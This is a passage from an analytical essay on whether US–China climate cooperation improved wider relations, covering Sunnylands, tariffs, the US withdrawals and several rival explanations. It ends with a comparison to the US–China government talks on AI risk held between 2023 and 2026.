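The suspension was never complete. At the UN conference in Egypt that November, Xie said unofficial exchanges with the Americans had continued throughout, according to S&P Global. He and Kerry knew each other well enough to keep talking when they had no authority to negotiate.

Biden and Xi agreed to resume official talks when they met in Bali on 14 November 2022. The talks did not restart until the following summer, partly because a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023 and set off another quarrel. SIPRI puts the interruption at 11 months. Secretary of State Antony Blinken went to Beijing in June 2023, followed by Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen in early July and Kerry in the middle of that month.

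The presidents decided to repair relations, diplomats and finance officials went first, and climate cooperation was one of the things that benefited. If climate cooperation had been steadying the relationship, one would expect the climate envoys to have gone first and made the other talks easier.

After Kerry's four-day visit, the United States Institute of Peace wrote that climate might offer "a tentative path for rebuilding trust". It also reported that some officials on both sides saw climate as an easy subject for resetting relations. The visit produced no breakthrough. Bland noted in *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda* that, while Kerry was in Beijing, Xi told a conference that China alone would decide the path and pace of its climate action.

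Kerry and Xie finished a new agreement that November at Sunnylands, where Obama and Xi had met ten years earlier. CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* sets out the agreement's main terms.

- The two governments would finally start the working group they had agreed on in Glasgow, and set up a technical group on methane and other gases besides carbon dioxide.
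- Their next climate targets, for 2035, would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. China had not promised this before.
- Each would build five large projects to capture carbon dioxide by 2030, and they would revive a joint forum on energy efficiency.
- They would host a meeting on methane together at the coming UN conference in Dubai.

The second item filled a gap in the Joint Announcement of 2014, in which China's promise had covered only carbon dioxide. China kept to this item too. In September 2025, eight months after the United States had again given notice that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, Xi announced that China would cut its net emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7–10 percent below their peak by 2035. The cut was smaller than many specialists had wanted, but it covered the gases Xie had agreed to include.

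The governments published the Sunnylands Statement a day before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. There the presidents restored the military talks, resumed cooperation on drugs and agreed to hold talks on AI. Several of the subjects that China had cut off together therefore resumed at about the same time. CSIS saw the climate statement as a possible sign of "a more general willingness to stabilize relations". That is probably right, and it makes the climate deal a symptom of the improvement in relations. Because the deal came first, anyone who looked only at November 2023 could mistake it for the cause.

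### Tariffs on the products of climate policy

Both envoys retired soon afterwards. Xie's successor was the diplomat Liu Zhenmin, and Kerry's was Podesta, who had helped negotiate the Joint Announcement. Liu visited Washington in May 2024, and in early September Podesta went to Beijing, where the working group met. Wang and Bland take this as evidence that formal structures keep contact going when the people change.

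Later in the month of Liu's visit, Biden announced higher tariffs on goods that both countries needed to meet their targets. The first increases took effect a few weeks after Podesta's visit. The rate rose to 100 percent on Chinese electric cars, 50 percent on solar cells and 25 percent on lithium-ion batteries for electric cars. By then China dominated these industries even more than it had dominated solar panels in 2012. Biden's main climate law, passed in 2022, had given large subsidies to build up American competitors, and the administration did not want cheap imports to ruin them.

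China objected but did not suspend the climate talks. It had complained to Kerry about American restrictions on solar and battery parts in July 2023, but had still signed the Sunnylands Statement. The new tariffs also cost China less than the rates suggest, because Chinese companies sold hardly any electric cars in the United States. As in the solar cases of 2012–2014, climate diplomacy continued alongside the clean-energy trade dispute, but the two governments increasingly treated clean energy as an industrial competition. Yu thinks the tariffs made climate cooperation less likely, but Trump's return ended that cooperation before their effect became clear.

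### The second withdrawal

Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement again on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This exit was much faster than the first because the three-year waiting period no longer applied. The United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 and ceased to be a member on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025).

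On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on leaving the 1992 climate convention itself, which his first administration had not left. According to Just Security, the memorandum defined withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to" the body and did not clearly commit the United States to a formal exit. The formal notice came on 27 February 2026 and takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). In December 2026 the United States is therefore still a member of the convention, though outside the Paris Agreement. No other country has announced that it would leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate action*.

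This exit may last longer than the first. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a president wanting to return after February 2027 would have to rejoin the convention first. Eighteen members of the House of Representatives went to the UN conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 to argue for returning to the agreement. One of them, Yassamin Ansari, admitted that other countries had lost trust in the United States and thought that the country would need a Democratic president in 2029 to return to climate leadership, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The executive branch had sent no delegation to the previous year's conference in Brazil, Scientific American reported.

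Trump also abandoned the 2035 target that Biden had submitted in 2024. According to Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, the UN's annual emissions report found that this had made greater warming more likely. In 2025, the year by which Obama had promised Xi a 26–28 percent cut in US emissions, emissions growth in the G20 countries slowed, and the report named the United States as the major exception.

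### A thaw without climate

In 2025 the trade war escalated again. American tariffs on Chinese goods briefly passed 100 percent, and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Then relations improved. When Xi came to Washington in September 2026, Trump received him warmly, and the two governments extended their trade truce by two months and continued work on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis and to set up a channel for incidents involving AI, according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

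Specialists in 2009 thought that climate work might eventually help with subjects like military crisis communication. The two governments made progress on such communication while they had no climate partnership and while the United States was leaving the climate convention. The improvement may turn out to be shallow, since analysts saw no breakthrough on the main disputes, but climate cooperation was clearly not necessary for it.

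The summit's only result with an obvious bearing on emissions was about coal. The White House said China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028. *China's '10 million tonnes' US coal bet is about more than energy* (2026) reports that Beijing has not confirmed the amount and that China does not need the coal. China mined about 4.85 billion tonnes in 2025, and its imports fell by almost a tenth that year, to about 490 million tonnes. Ten million tonnes would be about 2 percent of those imports.

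The purchase is an easy concession for Beijing because it pleases Trump without opening any industry that China wants to protect. It would probably add little to China's emissions if it only replaced coal from elsewhere. China bought more than 12 million tonnes of American coal in 2024, before the tariff dispute almost stopped the trade, according to Enerdata's *China agrees to import at least 10 Mt of US coal* (2026). If China buys only the minimum, it will import less American coal in each of the two years than it did in Biden's last year as president.

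## What the cases show together, and the rival explanations

Between 2013 and 2016 the United States and China cooperated, or tried to, in at least eleven fields besides their emission targets. The table lists the answers to the four questions for each field.

| Field | After the Joint Announcement? | Same people or channels? | Enough explanation without climate? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
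| Refrigerants | Partly: understanding in June 2013, treaty amendment in October 2016 | Yes: Stern and Xie | Partly: a suitable treaty and substitutes already existed | Yes |
| Aircraft emissions | Yes: promise in September 2016 | Partly: a climate document, but aviation officials had to act on it | No: the promise came out of the climate work | No: China took no part from 2021 to 2025 |
| Solar trade | No agreement | No | Protection of industry explains the failure | Duties stayed in place |
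| Investment treaty | No: main advance in July 2013 | No: only the same high-level dialogue | Yes: China's reform plans, summit deadlines | No: talks lapsed in 2017 |
| Commercial hacking | Yes for the promise (September 2015), no for the fall in hacking (from mid-2014) | No: police and security officials | Yes: threat of sanctions | For two or three years |
| Military safety rules | No: Xi proposed the talks in June 2013 | No: defence officials | Yes: close calls, summit deadlines | Partly: some dangerous encounters continued |
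| Restraint in the South China Sea | Yes: summer of 2016 | No sign of it | Yes: the G20 summit, a new Philippine president | No: US patrols resumed that October |
| Ebola and health in Africa | Partly: response from August 2014, memoranda in 2015 | No: health and aid agencies | Yes: the epidemic, China's trade and image | No: no coordination on Ebola in 2019 |
| Iran's nuclear programme | Partly: joint proposals since 2006, agreement in July 2015 | Partly: Kerry and Moniz on the American side | Yes: oil, sanctions, the six-country talks | Until the US withdrew in May 2018 |
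| Nuclear security | Partly: joint work since 2010, new pledges in March 2016 | No: nuclear agencies | Yes: a decade of technical work | For a while |
| North Korea | Partly: UN sanctions since 2006, much tougher from March 2016 | Partly: Kerry cited climate as an example | Yes: nuclear tests, the THAAD dispute | At least until 2017 |

In eight of the eleven fields, something other than climate is enough to explain the cooperation. There was no cooperation on solar trade. The remaining two fields, refrigerants and aircraft emissions, are both climate policy, and China did not act on what it had written about aircraft emissions.

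The timing is slightly more consistent with spillover. The promise on hacking, the health memoranda and the newer nuclear security pledges all came after November 2014. But in most fields the two governments had begun serious work by the end of 2013.

In most of the fields where the two governments reached agreements, both wanted the result for their own reasons, and neither would have been in much danger if the other had cheated. They made no progress where an agreement would have needed real trust, as with advance notice of missile launches or limits on their own nuclear weapons, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the strong claim were true.

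The Joint Announcement also had both features and would fit in the table as a twelfth row. Climate cooperation was probably another product of the conditions that made the other agreements possible, rather than the cause of those agreements.

Comparisons with other countries also fit this. Britain reached a deal with China on hacking, the European Union reached one on solar panels, and Russia took part in the Iran agreement, all without a climate partnership like the American one.

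### Summits as a common cause

In his Georgetown University interview, Stern called the annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue an "action-forcing event" because the two sides used it each year to announce new agreements. Presidential summits worked the same way.

Obama was already due in Beijing for the 2014 APEC summit when Stern's team thought of the joint targets. This mostly rules out the indirect form of spillover, in which a climate deal makes a summit worth holding. It is harder to rule out for Xi's state visit in September 2015, because a successful meeting the year before may have made the visit easier to arrange.

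If summits were the common cause, a summit without a climate deal should produce a similar set of agreements, and a climate deal without a summit should produce few agreements on other issues. The September 2026 summit produced agreements on trade, military crises and AI incidents but none on climate. Kerry and Xie issued their Shanghai statement in April 2021 with no bilateral summit approaching, and no agreement on trade or military affairs followed that spring. These are only two cases, under different presidents, but both fit the common-cause explanation.

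A deadline alone does not produce an agreement. The investment treaty remained unfinished after several summits, and the Beijing summit of 2014 did not restart the suspended cyber talks. Deadlines seem to make officials finish agreements that both governments already want, or that one of them has become afraid to refuse.

Official lists of results can make the link between climate cooperation and cooperation on other issues look stronger than it was. The June 2016 Dialogue produced a list of 120 outcomes, according to China-US Focus' *Climate Change Outcomes of the 2016 Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2016). More than 50 concerned climate, energy or the environment, and most of the outcomes appeared to repeat earlier agreements. A count of outcomes would show climate cooperation and other cooperation growing together, partly because officials had relisted old promises. Promises can also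 stay on such lists after a government has stopped acting on them. Hauger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that joint work on aviation emissions had set "an important precedent", although China was still outside the scheme.

Deadlines also don't explain why the two presidents were so keen to have things to announce. The political scientist David Victor told The Wire China in 2022 that the Paris Agreement was possible partly because of an "accident of history": late in Obama's presidency, both governments were looking for ways to cooperate. That wish may be the deeper common cause, with the summits determining when agreements were announced. It would explain why agreements appeared in so many unrelated fields in the same few years, and why several of them did not last long after Obama left office.

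### Four readings of the record

Some Chinese scholars expected climate cooperation to steady the relationship. Shortly before the 2014 summit, Shi Yinhong, who directed the Center on American Studies at Renmin University in Beijing, argued in Dialogue Earth's *Climate offers salve for US-China tension* that it could help ease a sharpening conflict. But in Shi's account, good relations came before climate cooperation, since real contact on climate began in the last years of George W. Bush's presidency, when strategic relations were better than in 2014.

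Chinese writers who looked back on the partnership mostly claimed less for it. An article from the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) called climate and energy cooperation "a highlight" of the relationship, but credited cooperation on other issues, such as Syria's chemical weapons and peace in Afghanistan, with helping regional stability. Hao Min, a professor at the University of International Relations in Beijing, called climate a "bright spot" but "more of a symbol at the strategic level" in a Georgetown University exchange published with Lewis's *It is in the U.S. Interest to Continue Cooperating with China* (2016). Hao blamed this partly on a lack of political trust.

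Stern recalled in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (I)*, a podcast based on a November 2024 interview, that Xi also called climate a "bright spot" when he met Obama in Paris in 2015. But cooperation on climate can go well without supporting other parts of the relationship.

That is roughly how climate appears in *The Tipping Point*, a 2015 essay by the China specialist David Lampton. He warned that each country's fears of the other were closer to outweighing its hopes than at any time since they established relations. He listed climate progress among a few encouraging signs, along with better military exchanges and the investment treaty talks. Lampton saw debate in both countries moving from engagement to hedging and then towards deterrence, and thought that perceived security threats ultimately outweigh economic and cultural interests.

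Lampton's list of causes helps to explain why climate cooperation had so little effect on the rest of the relationship. American confidence about the direction of Chinese politics was fading, the balance of power was shifting, and each side's new weapons led the other to build more. Emission targets had no bearing on any of these. Lampton predicted, though, that cooperation on shared problems would not stay insulated from security competition and would shrink as that competition grew.

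Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University saw the same contrast a year later. Freeman (2016), in *Challenges to Climate Action and Importance of U.S.-China Cooperation*, described the Paris Agreement as standing out while friction grew over more and more issues. Wu Xinbo, who heads the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, called this mix of friction and cooperation a "new normal". Wu (2015), in *论中美关系的新常态* (On the New Normal in China–US Relations), described 2014 as a year when both increased. A year later, Wu (2016), in *新常态下中美关系发展的特征与趋势* (Features and Trends of China–US Relations under the New Normal), found that friction was still rising but efforts to stabilise the relationship had succeeded. That finding could fit the anchor idea, though Wu's summary of the year does not single out climate.

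A third group of writers, including Tu (2022) in *Sino-American Climate Diplomacy*, argued that the two countries would have to improve their overall relations before they could work closely on climate. Chinese officials said much the same. In January 2021, after Kerry had called climate a "standalone issue", a Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that cooperation in one field, unlike greenhouse flowers, could not bloom in a winter chill. That April, Beijing did not confirm that Xi would attend Biden's climate summit until Kerry had accepted an invitation to Shanghai.

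The American side, too, sometimes treated good relations as a means to a climate deal. The Diplomat (2024) describes better relations with China as a key part of the Obama administration's climate strategy, with the Paris conference as the deadline. The specialists of 2009 had hoped instead that climate cooperation would improve relations. One of them, Lieberthal, told The Wire China in 2022 that each country now saw the other as "quite unreliable" and that their climate cooperation was getting "pretty much nowhere". Victor said in the same article that climate ties were "never going to be deeper than the larger political context".

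Against this argument, climate cooperation did best from 2014 to 2016, when disputes at sea and over hacking were getting worse. The argument works better as a claim that relations must be above some minimum for the two governments to cooperate, but need not be improving. Stern told NewsChina that relations under Obama were never easy but were much less strained than they later became. However, nobody has said in advance where that minimum lies, and the two governments still reached climate agreements in 2021 and 2023.

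Tu also claims that, by joining the Paris Agreement, China helped Obama leave a climate legacy "in exchange for less contentious bilateral relations". This fits poorly with Tu's first claim, because a bargain of that kind does not depend on trust. If China did make such a bargain, it was a poor one, since it was followed the next year by more American patrols near Chinese-held reefs, American support for the tribunal's award, and THAAD.

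Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, wrote in a 2021 commentary carried by Zawya that the two governments might be using climate cooperation to keep their rivalry from becoming outright enmity, but that any spike in tension would damage the climate work. Pei therefore expected only small steps, which could test trust without requiring much of it.

Scott Moore of the University of Pennsylvania doubted that partnership was the best way to lower emissions. In a 2021 ChinaFile discussion with Isabel Hilton and others, Moore wrote that tension had "almost entirely blotted out" the bright spot of the Obama years, and that an effective approach would have to rely more on competition. Moore argued that the country that did the most would profit from selling clean technology and gain influence by helping poorer countries pay for it. Moore cited an American technology bill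 worth about $250 billion, which its supporters wanted largely to compete with China, as evidence that rivalry could raise money. Hilton disagreed and thought the 2014 deal was still the template.

Xi's 2020 targets give Moore's view some support, because China adopted them without any partnership. In September 2021 Xi also promised, without a joint deal, that China would build no more coal-fired power plants abroad. But Moore's race needs two willing competitors, and since January 2025 the American government has shown little interest in it. Competition has also brought tariffs on the products. Moore was asking what would reduce emissions, and even if competition does that better, the partnership could still have improved relations.

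Insulation fits the table best for the years of the partnership. The relations-first argument better explains what came later, when a new president and then a crisis over Taiwan ended the cooperation. Together, the two explanations suggest that bad relations can stop climate cooperation much more easily than climate cooperation can improve relations. Either government can suspend talks in a day, but easing a dispute over Taiwan or surveillance flights takes decisions by both, including by officials who have nothing to do with climate.

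### Would relations have been worse without it?

A defender of spillover can accept all this and still argue that relations would have been worse without the climate partnership. The two governments got through the theft of millions of American personnel records, the tribunal's award and the quarrel over THAAD without a rupture. Throughout, they had a joint project that was going well and that neither president wanted to lose. Kerry and Xie stayed in contact while relations deteriorated, which an article in Dialogue Earth treats as evidence of the power of personal diplomacy.

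James Steinberg, deputy secretary of state early in Obama's presidency, argues in *What Went Wrong?* that counterfactuals are "inherently impossible to prove" but also indispensable, since nobody can judge a policy without some idea of the alternative. He picks decisions where somebody at the time was pressing for a different course, and works through what would probably have followed. He also warns that bad outcomes after China joined the World Trade Organization do not prove that its membership caused them. The same caution applies to good outcomes that followed a climate deal, and to the trade war that began after the partnership ended.

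A realistic alternative of this sort to the Joint Announcement was for China to keep to its July 2014 answer that a deal would have to wait until 2015. Obama would still have gone to Beijing in November 2014, and the two governments would probably still have announced the visas, the tariff understanding and the military memoranda. The cyber talks were already suspended, and China was already dredging in the Spratlys. In September 2015, Xi would still have sent his envoy to Washington in response to the threat of sanctions. Preparations for Paris would have suffered, but it is hard to find anything outside climate policy that would have gone differently.

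A larger imagined change helps the defence more. If the two governments had never built a partnership and had gone into Paris as opponents, as they did at Copenhagen, they might have quarrelled publicly over emissions in the same months as they did over hacking. Each president would also have had less reason to make the 2016 meetings succeed. Relations could well have been somewhat worse. But most of the benefit here comes from avoiding a fight about climate, which is the modest benefit that the 2009 warnings implied.

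Steinberg also doubts that a single decisive moment usually sets the course of relations, and thinks an accumulation of smaller decisions is at least as likely to do so. Climate contact might have worked this way, by making many officials slightly more patient. That effect would be real even though no single incident would show it.

The most useful further evidence would be a memoir by a defence or security official who remembered softening a response to protect the climate work, but nobody seems to have published one. Stern's memoir covers the climate side. He rejects the idea that the two countries had become a "G2" running climate policy for the world and writes, as quoted by RealClearWire, that "we still disagreed on pivotal points". The Wire China quotes him saying in 2016, about his friendship with Xie, that countries act on their interests, "not because their guy likes our guy", although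 trust between two negotiators improves their chance of finding common ground.

A crisis that the two governments handled through climate contacts would be even better evidence, but no such case is known. Wang Yi raised other subjects during Kerry's climate visit in September 2021, but he did so to apply pressure.

### What the polls show

Haenle and Sherman hoped that visible cooperation would change public opinion and so give leaders more room to act. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans about China almost every year since 2005, and *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) gives the full series. Pew moved from telephone interviews to an online panel around 2020, and the panel produced more negative answers, so the two halves of the table are not comparable.

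| Spring survey | Favourable | Unfavourable | Official climate cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *By telephone* | | | |
| 2012 | 41% | 40% | Limited |
| 2013 | 36% | 51% | Beginning |
| 2014 | 35% | 55% | Active |
| 2015 | 38% | 54% | Active, after the Joint Announcement |
| 2016 | 37% | 55% | Active, after Paris |
| 2017 | 43% | 47% | Lapsing |
| 2018 | 38% | 48% | None |
| 2019 | 26% | 60% | None |
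| *Online panel* | | | |
| 2021 | 21% | 77% | Resuming |
| 2022 | 16% | 82% | Active but thin |
| 2023 | 14% | 83% | Suspended |
| 2024 | 16% | 81% | Active |
| 2025 | 21% | 77% | Ended |
| 2026 | 27% | 71% | None |

The Joint Announcement and the Paris Agreement had no visible effect on American opinion of China as a whole. Among Democrats, who were more likely to welcome a climate deal, favourable views of China rose from 40 percent in 2014 to 45 percent in 2015, then slipped to 42 percent. Among Republicans, they stayed between 28 and 30 percent. The rise among Democrats may reflect the climate deal, but differences of a few points within one party can easily be due to chance.

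Unfavourable views rose by 15 points between 2012 and 2014 and then stopped rising during the partnership's best years, which fits the anchor idea, but the later figures don't support it. Opinion improved in the spring of 2017, when the partnership was lapsing, and it improved more among Republicans than Democrats. It got worse in 2022, after Biden had restored climate contact, and improved in 2025 and 2026, after Trump had ended it again. Tariffs, the pandemic and the tone set by each president probably moved these numbers much more than climate did. The surveys also cover only Americans, so they can't show whether the partnership gave Xi more room at home.

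Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing measure relations differently, by scoring events between the two governments. In principle, these scores are closer to what the anchor idea is about, because they track what governments do. But a climate agreement is itself a friendly event that raises the score, so a researcher would have to remove the climate events before checking whether the rest of the relationship had become any calmer.

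### How much so few cases can settle

Most of the agreements in the eleven fields came out of the same few summits between Obama and Xi, so the fields are not independent tests. Something unusual about either president or those three years could have affected them all. The cases also cover only one pair of countries. A better test would compare several pairs of rivals, some with a climate partnership and some without.

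Obama and Xi both wanted a success. This makes a common cause a more likely explanation, since leaders who want one agreement often want others. It also made conditions unusually good for spillover. Climate had the presidents' attention, the envoys were friends, and officials had said in advance that they expected the cooperation to spread. If spillover is hard to find under those conditions, it is unlikely to be strong where leaders care less. But Chinese power and American fears of it were both growing quickly, so a small steadying effect could have gone unnoticed.

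Most of the testimony is also American, and accounts of why Xi and his colleagues acted as they did are largely second-hand. This matters most for hacking and the summer of 2016, where it is unclear why Beijing held back.

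## US–China talks on AI risk, and how far the comparison holds

Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, a day after their governments published the Sunnylands climate statement. That order would fit spillover from climate to AI, but later events don't fit it. The AI talks stalled in 2024 while the climate working group was still meeting, and the two governments revived the AI talks in 2026, when they had no climate partnership.

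### Official talks since 2023

The first round of talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology officials, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from several technical ministries. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and never held a second round under Biden.

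On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, credits this to the Geneva round. The round may have helped, but neither president had to change much. The United States, Britain and France had declared the same policy for their own weapons in 2022, and nothing suggests that China planned to let a machine decide. The understanding does not provide for inspections or define human control. It was still an achievement, because four months earlier China had suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan.

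Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped until Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI, as a Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called the agreement one of the visit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks.

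The talks started after about four months. The first session was in September, during the two countries' eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another exchange. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House expected the exchange "by" November and China "in" November. AI was again one of many topics. The presidents also objected to charging ships for using international waterways and ruled out a nuclear-armed Iran, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

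People close to the Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, that September's session had been too rushed for specifics. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What the November AI Talks Will Discuss) listed what the two sides still had to agree on: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen if a government failed to report one.

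Neither government said much about these questions in public. The news site Wallstreetcn reported that Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, declined on 8 October to say when the next round would take place or whether senior officials would attend. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

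Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

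It is unclear whether the separate round planned for November took place. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as due that month, in a caption to a commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026). According to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), Bessent said in September that senior officials would discuss AI again in Shenzhen, so the two governments may count their meetings there as the promised round.

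### Who expects the talks to steady relations

In 2009, American specialists expected the trust built through climate work to help with other strategic problems. Few people expect as much from the AI talks. Most supporters make some version of the weak claim, that regular contact will keep disputes from getting worse.

After the September summit, for example, analysts said that its new working groups on AI, military matters and trade could help prevent disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, made the narrower case that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such a crisis. Some analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) came closer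 to the strong claim. They thought modest steps on AI could lead towards deeper diplomatic ties, but considered substantial cooperation unlikely any time soon.

Bessent promised little in a New York speech nine days before the Shenzhen meeting. He said the dialogue should reduce shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the two sides would compare methods of testing models. He also said neither country should have illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

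Chinese writers are more inclined to connect AI with the whole relationship. Just before the May summit, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, named AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge the two countries share. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a large foreign policy think tank, called AI an area where the two countries needed to build "constructive strategic stability". That phrase echoes the summit's slogan, which Fudan University (2026) reported as "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability" promoted by Xi and Trump. Xi had used climate in the same way in 2015, when he told Obama that it could illustrate his "new type of great-power relations". Beijing's readiness to present AI as an example of good relations is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officials expect AI talks to improve relations.

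Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing wanted the two countries to work on AI risks and also to use AI for public goods such as climate action and health. Sun also proposed extending the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia, and specifying in more detail what it requires. Both steps would deepen cooperation on AI, which is a more modest hope than cooperation spreading to Taiwan or trade.

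Sun's colleague Xiao Qian thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects on which the two countries clearly share a risk, such as the danger that a malfunctioning AI system might look like a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not let the United States bring it under rules Washington had written alone. All these Chinese views come from aisafetychina, which noted that they do not represent official policy.

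Sceptics in both countries mostly point to competition. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argued that the May summit left strategic competition unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts (*Predictability Without Breakthrough*, 2026). According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought that the United States had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway.

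### What former negotiators think is possible

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked two groups of experts what the talks could achieve, and the newsletter ChinaTalk published the results shortly before the September summit. The first group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The second was six people who worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, which diplomats call Track II. Both groups rated twelve topics from 1 to 5, once for the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress and once for the topic's importance in reducing serious risks.

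Both groups thought cooperation on these topics would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it was feasible. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance. One was nuclear risk, on which the governments already had an understanding. The other was using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

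The ratings come from only 13 people, most of whom Kimmel knew professionally, so they are not a survey of expert opinion. But the gap between the groups is still informative. The people working on AI safety or in the unofficial talks were more hopeful, much as the climate specialists of 2009 were hopeful about climate. The former officials had watched dialogues with China fail for years, though they may also be too ready to expect another failure.

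Four topics did best when Kimmel combined the two ratings:

- AI models that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- the risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

These topics resemble the work on nuclear security and Ebola under Obama. Both governments want to keep such weapons from terrorists, and they can discuss how to do so without much trust. If the AI talks succeed on these topics, they will have done so where cooperation was always easier than in some other parts of the relationship.

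Kimmel hopes that simple exchanges of information will grow into more ambitious cooperation on AI, but does not predict that this will improve relations generally. In the article, Kimmel mentions the climate talks only as one of the things China suspended after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

### Climate and AI compared

The climate record is a better guide to the AI talks on some points than others. The table compares the seven features that probably mattered most.

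| Feature | Climate, 2013–2016 | AI, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from acting alone | Large: cleaner air, new industries | Partial: safer models at home, little protection from foreign ones |
| Checking promises | Possible in outline, from energy data | Difficult for most promises |
| Closeness to military power | Slight | Direct |
| Trade restrictions | Duties on solar panels and polysilicon | US controls on the chips that AI needs |
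| Dependence on leaders | Heavy, and American parties divided | Heavy, but Biden and Trump both held talks |
| UN process | Paris conference on a fixed date | No comparable negotiation |
| Envoys | Stern and Xie, who first met in 2009 | No lasting pair |

A country that burns less coal gets cleaner air, and each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids helps the climate whatever other countries do. Some AI safety work is similar. A company that tests its model before release protects its own customers even if its foreign competitors test nothing. But protection against misuse depends on the least careful developer. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one capable model without safeguards, so strict American rules would achieve little if an equally capable Chinese model were free to download, and vice versa. Each government therefore has more reason than it had on climate to want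 the other's cooperation, but less reason to act first.

Slowing AI development is harder still, because a country that slows down may give its rival a military advantage. The United States did not have to worry about that when its power plants burned less coal. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 but warned in the same statement that Chinese companies might pull ahead, according to ABC News.

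Promises about AI are also harder to check. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns. The data are imperfect, and China revised its own coal figures sharply upward in 2015, but no government can hide a whole power industry. But a foreign government cannot see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it, and it cannot easily tell whether a company has kept quiet about an incident.

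The 2015 cyber agreement, which depended on what a government knew and intended, is the closer precedent. Kimmel calls it short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. The promise Bessent described after Shenzhen has the same weakness, since each government can decide for itself which military actions are "major" and what counts as human involvement.

AI is much more closely tied to military power than emission targets were. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using (AsiaOne). That link to military power makes an agreement less likely, but an agreement would also matter more. Climate cooperation was possible partly because it affected so little else, which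 is also why it could do little for the rest of the relationship. Limits on military AI would directly affect the two countries' new weapons, which David Lampton listed in 2015 as one of the causes of distrust.

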